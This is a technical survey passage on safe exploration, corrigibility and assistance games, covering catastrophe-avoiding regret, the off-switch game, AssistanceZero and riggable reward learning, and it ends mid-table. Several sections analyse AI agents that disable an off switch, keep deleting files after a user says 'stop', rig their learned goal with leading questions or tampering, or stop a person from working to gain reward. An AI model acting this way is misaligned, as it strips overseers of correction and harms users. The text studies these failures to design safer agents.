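Regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, can still include an unlimited number of disasters. If each disaster adds 1 to regret and regret grows as √T, there may be about 32 disasters in 1,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million rounds. The average loss per round falls from about 0.03 to 0.001, which looks like progress as long as the agent can carry on after each disaster.

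If a single disaster ends everything, the agent has to survive every round. With an independent chance p of ruin per round, its chance of surviving T rounds is (1 − p)^T. If p is 0.1 per cent, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. To keep the total risk over those rounds below 1 per cent, the risk in each round must be no more than about one in 100,000.

Learning may reduce the risk over time, but whether that is enough depends on how quickly the risk falls.

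| Chance of ruin in round t | Chance of surviving 1,000 rounds | Chance of surviving a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 0.001/√t | 94% | 14% |
| 0.001/t² | 99.8% | 99.8% |

In the middle row, the average risk per round approaches zero, just as average regret does under an ordinary guarantee. But the agent will still come to ruin if it runs long enough, because the risks add up without limit. Plaut and colleagues therefore set a stricter target for avoiding catastrophe, which requires total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

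The same arithmetic applies when one agent serves many people. In the files example, random exploration destroyed wanted files about once in 300 decisions. If the agent makes one such decision for each of 1,000 unrelated users, the chance that at least one of them loses wanted files is over 96 per cent.

### Why asymptotic optimality leads to disaster

No agent can guarantee a good result from the start in every environment, so some theorists ask only for asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. In the strong form, the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value still available shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate. In the weak form, only the gap's average over time must do so. Leike and colleagues proved that posterior sampling satisfies a related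 version, in which the expected gap shrinks to zero.

Falling into a trap doesn't count against an agent under the definition of asymptotic optimality, because once every available action is equally bad, any action is optimal. Leike and colleagues warned that the definition gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore all of them, in case one contains a hidden reward.

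*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behavior in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, provided the best reward it can achieve in the true environment stays below the maximum possible. For any event the agent has not yet caused, there is a computable environment that matches the true one until the event occurs and gives maximal reward afterward. To be optimal in that environment, the agent must keep trying to cause the event, and it cannot tell the two environments apart until it succeeds. This holds even when the event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent eventually destroys itself unless it first loses the ability to do so.

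1. Suppose that some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and that the agent gives up on a particular course of action there after n attempts.
2. Consider a second environment that is identical up to this point, but in which the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever.
3. The agent has seen the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never makes that attempt.
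4. In the second environment it therefore falls short of the best available value forever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

The agent must therefore try every course of action in every recurring situation, infinitely often. If one of them has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 per cent, the chance of survival falls below 1 per cent by the 500th attempt. The agent can escape destruction only if it stops having recurring, recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with some minimum probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated.

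The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning a course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever. An agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. This assumption matters little in practice, because the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even when a heaven exists. The result for the weak form is slightly more limited, since it covers only dangerous situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

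Cohen and colleagues concede that "incapacitated" would be an odd word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing much of its normal capacity. That is plausible for self-destruction but less so for other harms. The theorem covers any event, including the permanent loss of a user's files. An asymptotically optimal assistant that runs forever will either cause that loss or reach a point where it no longer has the opportunity. A user can bring about the second outcome by keeping backups that the assistant cannot touch, which leaves the assistant as useful as before.

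Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, sources of reward, and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. They tested posterior sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explore to gain information. Over 20 runs, these agents explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent, which left its exploration to a mentor who knew where the traps were, did better than all three. The result illustrates the theorem but gives little indication of how soon an agent would come to harm in a more realistic setting.

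#### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its posterior, can avoid this outcome by giving up on exploration. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the other action never giving a reward. Otherwise, that action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps taking the certain 1/2 and never finds out if the other action starts giving rewards at step 1,000.

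A reader of Cohen's forum post on the paper *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* asked why we shouldn't simply use Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores and learns depends entirely on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. It balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent, but nothing guarantees that the balance is right. With a badly chosen prior, it may avoid harmless actions as well as dangerous ones. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a forum post on learning a person's values with an advisor's help, calls this excessive caution "Bayesian paranoia".

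Another reader objected that real agents know more than the theorem assumes. People can do well with less exhaustive exploration because they don't need to prepare for the laws of physics changing tomorrow. Cohen agreed about physics, but argued that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection considerably narrows where the theorem applies. The proof requires the agent to take seriously an environment in which the hundredth repetition of a harmful act brings paradise, and a designer can exclude such environments. Excluding them gives up the guarantee of success in every environment, but that matters little if most of those environments are absurd.

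### Is value learning only asymptotically safe?

Michael Cohen had shown that, under some assumptions, a certain agent would become safe in the long run with probability 1. He wanted a result that covered the agent's whole lifetime, but in the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* he doubted that one was possible.

Suppose an agent knows what counts as evidence of the values that humanity would endorse on reflection. It can presumably learn almost any set of values, depending on what it observes, so some sequence of observations would convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and they have a tiny but positive probability of producing that sequence. So no one can prove that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. This argument doesn't rule out safety in the long run, because the rate of flipped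 bits settles at a low level that a competent learner should be able to handle.

Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, but he wanted to know what designers should try to prove if lifetime safety with probability 1 is impossible. The argument about cosmic rays would apply equally to an agent with fixed values, or to any other computer controlling something dangerous, so the problem is not specific to value learning. Designers cannot achieve zero risk, but they could still aim to keep the total lifetime risk below some small number.

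One commenter objected to the post's title, arguing that a lack of stronger results doesn't show that they are impossible. The commenter suggested a finite-time bound guaranteeing that, by time T, the agent is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Such bounds are probably available for Markov decision processes, but probably not for environments in general. They would improve on a guarantee about the distant future, but they limit only how far the agent is from optimal at time T. Unless the bound compares the agent with one that acted well from the beginning, it permits a catastrophe before T, just as asymptotic optimality does.

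Another reply pointed to Kosoy's work with advisors, where the guarantee limits regret over the agent's whole life. The same discussion produced a proposal for environments outside the standard models. It assumes a baseline policy that, catastrophes aside, never gets too far from the best course, measured by the time needed to return to it. One objection was that returning is usually impossible in the real world. The proposal's defender answered that most superficially reasonable actions have no irreversible consequences that matter much, which would make the assumption approximately true and the guarantee approximately valid.

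Most of what an assistant does can be undone, since people can usually fix a badly worded draft or a misplaced file. But "most" is a weak basis for a guarantee when an agent acts often. If one reasonable-looking action in 1,000 does serious permanent harm, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of doing such harm within 1,000 actions. Assuming that mistakes can be reversed is good enough only if such actions are so rare that the agent is unlikely ever to take one, or if the agent can recognise them in advance.

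### The cost of never learning the goal

An agent could avoid all the dangers of exploration by choosing a policy now and never trying to learn more about what the person wants, but this can also turn out very badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) cites a proof that, for any policy an agent follows, there is some reward function under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst one available.

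For any reward function, let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under it. If the agent's policy earns v, its regret is M − v. If the person's values are the exact opposite, every total changes sign, so the best possible total is −m and the agent's regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half the full range or more. This holds for every policy, including doing nothing, so caution doesn't help.

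The result describes the worst case over all conceivable values, and real uncertainty is usually narrower. For example, the two hypotheses about the old files aren't exact opposites, and archiving has a regret of at most 4 under either. But small losses add up, as they did for the assistant that archived folder after folder without asking.

Designers may find it very hard to avoid the problem by specifying the person's values well enough at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which a fixed reward function must contain a prohibitive amount of information about the true one before it is safe for an agent to pursue. Watching the person doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function unless the observer assumes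 something about how the person turns wants into actions.

An agent that expects to learn the goal later can prepare to pursue it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that has a fixed chance of learning the true reward function at each step. Its best plan balances the average reward over its hypotheses until it learns the truth against its ability to do well afterwards under whichever hypothesis is true. If it will never learn the truth, it can do no better than maximise the average. Archiving the old files serves both aims, because it has the highest expected value now and the assistant can still delete or restore the files once it knows what the user wants.

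## Planning with uncertainty about values: assistance games

An agent that expects to learn a person's goal at a fixed rate can only prepare for when it will know the goal. Most agents can also learn the goal sooner by asking, by acting where the person can react, or by watching what the person does next. In an assistance game, the agent weighs these options against continuing with the task.

### A reward that only one player knows

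*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition of an assistance game, under the name in its title. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function by watching someone act, which has two faults as a way to build a helper. First, a robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the backup supplies are.

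The game has two players, a human and a robot, and consists of

- the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, and the probability of each next state;
- a set of reward parameters θ, each of which amounts to one value hypothesis;
- a reward, depending on the state, both actions and θ, that the two players share;
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know;
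- a discount factor γ for later rewards.

At the start, only the human learns θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's actions. The robot tries to maximise the shared reward without observing it. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules of the game don't require either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Working alone, the person would do best to make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would then conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, worth 1, the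 robot concludes that they like both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Compared with making two paperclips, the person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 from the robot's.

### Turning the game into a plan over beliefs

Assistance games are hard to solve because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game can be rewritten as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single planner in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. The robot can therefore act optimally while tracking only the current state and its posterior over θ.

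The rewritten problem is still very large. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a person and a robot cook together, and at each step each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. The robot doesn't know which recipe the person wants. Each of the planner's moves specifies one action for the robot and, for every possible recipe, one action for the person. Two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 moves, and ten recipes give over four million. Malik and colleagues found that the planner can compute the person's response from the robot's plan, so it only has to choose among the robot's four actions. Their method also allows for a person who makes mistakes, if the planner has a model of how that person's choices depend on the value of each option.

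A further simplification is to fix a model of the human in advance. The model gives the probability that a person with values θ takes each action in each state. The human then becomes part of the environment, like the weather, except that their behaviour carries information about θ. After each human action, the robot multiplies the probability of every hypothesis by the probability of that action under it, and rescales. The value of a robot action a at posterior b is then

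Value(b, a) = Σ b(θ) R(a; θ) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b after o),

where the first sum runs over hypotheses, the second runs over the possible responses o, and V is the value of continuing optimally.

The first term contains the full expected harm of the action, regardless of what the robot might learn from it. The second contains the benefit of acting later with a better posterior. An optimal planner therefore accounts for the harm of a test before running it, and needs no novelty bonus or random trials.

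With one folder of old files, asking the user and then doing what they want is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, compared with 5.3 for archiving, so the planner asks. Unlike posterior sampling, the planner averages over the hypotheses before choosing, so it can pick an action that isn't the best under any of them.

An optimal planner that takes a harm into account may still risk it. If the assistant can't ask and a wrong deletion always brings an immediate complaint, a planner with six or more similar folders ahead would delete the first one as an experiment. This is much like what posterior sampling did, and the risk to the user is the same. If the loss from a wrong deletion were 2,000 instead of 200, the planner would do this only with 55 or more folders. The user's protection therefore depends on the number someone has assigned to the loss.

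### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a robot should let a human stop it. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

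A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which is at least 0 and at least the average of U. So a robot that serves a rational human never gains by disabling its switch, and it strictly prefers to wait if U could be positive or negative.

For deleting the old files, U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −200 with probability 0.1. Deleting at once is worth −11, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, or 8 after subtracting 1 for the interruption. For archiving, waiting is worth 5.4 before subtracting the interruption, only 0.1 more than going ahead. The assistant should therefore propose the deletion but archive without asking.

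People also make mistakes when they approve or refuse actions. If the user decides wrongly with probability e, proposing deletion is worth 8 − 29e, which is less than the value of archiving when e exceeds about 9 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used a model in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier human.

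| How the user decides | Value of proposing deletion | Assistant's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always rightly | 8 | Propose deletion |
| Wrongly 5% of the time | 6.6 | Propose deletion |
| Wrongly 10% of the time | 5.1 | Archive |
| Noisily, β = 10 | 5.6 | Propose deletion |
| Noisily, β = 100 | 1.3 | Archive |
| Always wrongly | −21 | Archive |

With β = 10, the user refuses 27 per cent of the deletions they want but almost never approves a disastrous one, so waiting is still worthwhile. With β = 100, they approve 12 per cent of disastrous deletions.

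The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's competence. If we ignore the inconvenience of interrupting the user, an assistant that is 99 per cent sure the user wants the files deleted should wait only if the user errs less than about 17 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the limit falls to about 2 per cent. A robot that is certain of U should wait only for a human who never errs. A robot is right not to defer to some humans. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

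For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The slope of π, written π′, measures how closely the human's decision follows the action's real value. If the human presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and waiting can only lose value.

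Uncertainty thus gives a robot a reason to accept correction, but adding more than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots with this excess uncertainty had a stronger incentive to wait, but their loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions they could choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot serving a human who isn't fully rational will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. A model that outputs a single best estimate of the user's wishes lacks this uncertainty.

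The game also assumes that the human knows the value of the action and that the switch is the only source of information. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each side may have information that the other lacks, and even a robot that assists a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play. For example, an assistant may have checked that every file in a folder is a duplicate, while the user, who hasn't looked, would refuse to delete the folder. In that case, deleting it without waiting serves the user better. Letting the two communicate through a limited channel can even make the robot defer less.

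### AssistanceZero

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The building space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, each location can hold any of ten block types, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

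Their planner extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through future moves. In chess, the program knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither the goal nor the person's next move, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. At each step it

1. predicts from the history which block belongs in each location and what the person will do next;
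2. simulates many sequences of its own actions, drawing the person's responses from its predictions and averaging the reward over the goals it considers possible;
3. takes an action that did well in the search, observes what happens and revises its predictions.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with several other assistants. One learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used trial-and-error method, without search. Another, labelled "pretrained" below, learned to predict human building moves, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. A third was pretrained in the same way, then fine-tuned on recordings of an expert human assistant. The assistants worked with one simulated human in the first three rows and a more realistic one in the last four.

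| Assistant | Goal completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 90% | 240 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

The assistant trained with basic PPO learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about the plan were wrong and lost points, so it stopped guessing before it had learned to infer the person's intentions. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

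Sixteen people then took part in a user study. After a practice round, each built the same house four times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order of these conditions varied. Participants rated the helpfulness of each assistant on a five-point scale, and the averages were 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant, 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

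This exploration is harmless because anyone can remove a misplaced block. The results show that planning under uncertainty about goals can work on a large problem with real people. We can't infer from them how such a planner would behave when acting on one of its guesses could destroy something.

### Working out the goal in one round

A helper can plan much less if the person's first move reveals what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a class of games in which this happens. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

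A literal-minded robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants A must start by placing a block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to start at the side or on top. If the robot starts with probability b for A, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.2 that is only 1/3, so the robot still expects B and places its block on top. If the person starts on top instead, A is already impossible. A person who wants A therefore cannot get it, however rationally they act.

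Lazarski and Fisac's robot assumes instead that the person chooses their move to be understood. The person predicts how the literal-minded robot would respond to each move, and this robot predicts what the person would then do. A block at the side now means A and a block on top means B. As the person's assumed rationality increases, the robot's posterior on the right shape approaches 1, whatever it believed at the start.

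Their theorem covers games in which every goal has its own signalling moves and sending the signal sacrifices no value. For perfectly rational players, this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game, and computing it is about as easy as planning with a known goal. The old files example doesn't meet these conditions, because the user loses 1 unit of value by answering the assistant's question.

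The limit of perfect rationality is also a demanding assumption. When the starting probability of A is below 1/3 and the literal-minded robot almost always takes its preferred action, it builds B whatever the person does. The person's two moves then differ very little in value, so the person must be extremely sensitive to that difference for their choice of move to be a clear signal.

### When the true values are missing

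All these results assume that the person's true values are among the robot's hypotheses. Suppose the user of the old files wants the duplicates deleted and the originals kept, but the assistant considers only "delete the folder" and "keep the folder". When the user deletes a duplicate by hand, the assistant treats this as three times as likely if the user wants the whole folder gone than if the user wants it kept. The assistant starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the user wants the folder deleted. After three deletions the odds are 243 to 1, and deleting the folder looks better than asking. After five they are 2,187 to 1, a probability of 99.95 per cent.

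The assistant may delete the originals even after someone objects. If it assumes that people give the wrong instruction one time in ten, being told "stop" reduces the odds from 2,187:1 to 243:1. It still calculates that deletion is worth about 9.1 and archiving about 6.0, so it deletes them. More evidence makes this assistant more dangerous because it uses all the evidence to choose between two wrong answers.

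In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases of this kind, in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Pessimism is one response, but Carey argued for systems that shut down under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers can verify. The off-switch argument, by contrast, depends on the whole prior and the whole set of reward functions being right. Carey also found problems with the simple ways of adding such a module to a value learner.

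Listing the possibilities in ordinary language makes omissions less likely but doesn't prevent them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a small set of things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It could propose "delete only the duplicates", which a designer with two fixed hypotheses would have missed. If it doesn't, the assistant still has the problem of a missing hypothesis.

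### When the model of the human is wrong

A complete list of hypotheses isn't enough either, because every update also relies on a model of how people with those values behave. The assistant that read a user's silence as consent had the right two hypotheses but wrongly assumed that the user had been looking.

Lazarski and Fisac's block example shows how much can depend on assumptions about how people behave. Suppose A has a probability of 0.2 and people don't try to signal, so those who want B start at the side half the time. The literal-minded robot always builds B and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The robot that looks for signals takes every block at the side to mean A, so it is wrong whenever someone who wants B starts there, which is 40 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the concern that the results are sensitive to such assumptions, but reply that their robot at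 least gives people more control over the outcome. That is true for a person who understands the convention or learns it after one wrong shape.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the effect of the human model more directly. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and tested eight models of human behaviour. The models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real actions poorly, and the assistants trained with them performed worst when paired with other simulated humans. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

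People may also appear irrational because of how they are questioned. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options they can't rank, and who may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A system that is built to assume a complete ranking will treat the reversal as an error, and the off-switch game shows that a robot has less reason to defer to someone it considers error-prone. Companies commonly train language models on forced choices of this sort. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want systems that let people say the options are incomparable.

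*Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions that together ensure an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. The agent has to

- be able to infer what only the human knows;
- have control over whether it shuts down;
- serve a human who never requests shutdown when it isn't needed;
- know everything else that the human has observed.

An assistant on someone's computer would rarely meet the last two.

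### What approximate planners give up

The argument that a planner weighs each test correctly applies only to an exactly optimal plan, which nobody can compute for a realistic task. AssistanceZero searches a limited number of futures using learned predictions. If a search doesn't sample the one future in which the files mattered, the planner counts no harm. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant looks only one step ahead, comparing the value of acting now with that of asking one question and then acting, so it may miss cases where two questions together would settle a matter that neither would settle alone.

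*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms with proven guarantees for a human and an assistant who play the same game for T rounds while the human's preferences change. The algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a regret term that grows as T^(3/4). If the players agree on a code beforehand, the regret grows only as √T. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

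A guarantee of 63 per cent means little when disasters are far worse than ordinary results. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, so in the old-files example we rescale −200 to 0 and +10 to 1. The best pair of policies averages 9 per folder, or 0.995 on the new scale. Sixty-three per cent of that is about 0.63, or about −68 on the original scale. An assistant that deletes every folder without asking averages −11, well above that guarantee. The assistant in this model also sees the reward after each round, which an agent learning someone's values usually can't do.

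### Rigging the answer

An assistance game treats the person's values as settled before the robot acts. Many practical systems instead define the goal by the person's answers, which the agent may be able to influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when an agent learns a reward function and maximises it at the same time.

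In their experiment, an agent on a small grid has to choose a career. There is money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Taking the money earns 10 if the right career is banker, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 if it is doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1. The agent can visit its mother or father, and the first parent it asks tells it which career is right. If it asks neither, it gives each career a probability of 1/2.

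Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. If it asks, it has to pursue the stethoscope, for a reward of less than 1. If it doesn't ask, it can still count the money at half its value, so it goes straight north and expects ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. But the right career is doctor, so the money is worth nothing and the agent's true reward is −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues compared it with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy of going to ask her. This agent gains nothing by avoiding the question. It goes south at once and gets 0.9. The table also shows two other versions of the experiment, with the mother's answer taken as correct throughout.

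| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Expects | Truly gets | Counterfactual agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks its mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks its father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

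Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function that it expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on the environment and the agent's observations just tell it which environment it is in. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

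where R is a reward function, h is the agent's history, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent's goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to make its goal a win for the other side instead. Each goal has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

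The assistant with the old files could rig its learning through the wording of its questions. Suppose its designers define the user's wish as whatever the user answers, and that the question "Shall I clear out this junk?" gets a "yes" 99 per cent of the time, regardless of what the user wants. The assistant then calculates an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 for the leading question and only 8 for a neutral one. The leading question's true expected value is 0.99 × (−11) − 1, or about −11.9. A planner with an accurate model of how people respond to leading questions would treat this "yes" as carrying no information, and would ask the neutral question.

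If the assistant changes what the user wants, and not just what they say, an accurate model of their answers no longer solves the problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change over time, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences can change in response to the interaction.

Armstrong and colleagues propose to fix this by making any learning process counterfactual. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write that reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that they would have written had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope does not change its goal.

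The drawback is that the designers must choose the default policy and precisely define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance, and the agent must work out what would have happened in a world it never observes. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. An assistant bound to what the user would have said without its involvement could not gain by asking a leading question. But if it pointed out that the folder contained their tax records, and the user changed their mind for that reason, it would have to disregard the new answer too.

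## When a question is worth its cost

Even when a question is neutral and the user has already decided what they want, answering it takes up the user's time, so the question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve what the assistant does next. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to measure this improvement. Researchers now use the same measure to decide when language-model agents should interrupt their users.

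### Calculating the value of an answer

An agent that acts now takes the action with the highest expected value under its posterior b. Call that value V(b). If the agent asks a question first, each possible answer y changes its posterior, and it then takes the best action under the new one. The value of information is the average improvement:

VOI = Σ P(y) V(b after y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule for language-model agents. At each turn, the agent subtracts the cost of asking from the value of each question. It asks the question with the largest remainder, and it acts as soon as no remainder is positive.

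With the old files, the assistant can expect 9 if it gets a true answer and 5.3 if it archives without one, so the answer is worth 3.7. Asking subtracts 1, so asking and then acting is worth 8.0.

Users sometimes misread a question or click the wrong button, so the assistant has to treat the answer as evidence and choose the best action under its new posterior.

| How often the answer is right | After "delete" | After "keep" | Value of asking |
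|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Delete | Do nothing | 8.0 |
| 95% | Delete | Archive | 6.7 |
| 85% | Delete | Archive | 4.4 |
| 80% | Archive | Archive | 4.3 |

Asking is better than archiving without asking only if the user's answer is right more than about 89 per cent of the time. Below about 85 per cent, the answer is worth nothing, because the assistant would archive the files whatever the user said. If answers are right 95 per cent of the time, a question is worth slightly more than the 6.6 for proposing deletion in the off-switch game. Even at that accuracy, there is a 32 per cent chance after a "keep" that the user wants the files gone, so archiving them is better than leaving them alone.

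#### How much harm justifies a question

If a wrong deletion loses H instead of 200, deleting without asking is worth 9 − 0.1H, and posterior sampling is worth 8.1 − 0.09H. If the answers are true, asking is worth 8 whatever H is, because the assistant never deletes wanted files. Deleting without asking therefore beats asking only when H is below 10, that is, when a wrong deletion loses less than a right one gains. Posterior sampling beats asking only when H is below about 1.1.

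The value of an answer grows as 0.1H until H reaches 37. Beyond that point, the assistant would archive rather than delete if it couldn't ask, so the answer is worth 3.7 however large the loss. Asking then saves the benefit that archiving would have given up. If archiving were impossible, the assistant's best action without asking would be to do nothing, and a true answer would be worth 9.

When answers can be wrong, a larger H makes asking less attractive. If answers are right 95 per cent of the time, asking is better than archiving only when H is below 485. Above 685, even a "delete" answer doesn't justify deletion, so asking has no value.

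A simpler rule works when all mistakes are equally bad. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) considers an agent that reads a statement contradicting a preference it has on record. The user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the statement in a document. The agent should ask if the cost of the question plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the chance of error without asking. In the old files example, guessing "delete" is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so this rule would always recommend a nearly free question whose answer is right 95 per cent of the time. That is bad advice when H is above 685, because one mistake is then so much worse than the other.

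### Reducing uncertainty and improving the decision

An answer can make an agent much more certain without changing what it should do. Many systems nonetheless ask questions until they are confident enough, or choose the question they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. The table shows how answers about the old files affect both the agent's uncertainty and its decision, with H back at 200 and answers that are always true.

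| Probability that the user wants the files deleted | Uncertainty (entropy in bits) | Best action without asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | Do nothing | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | Archive | 2.5 |
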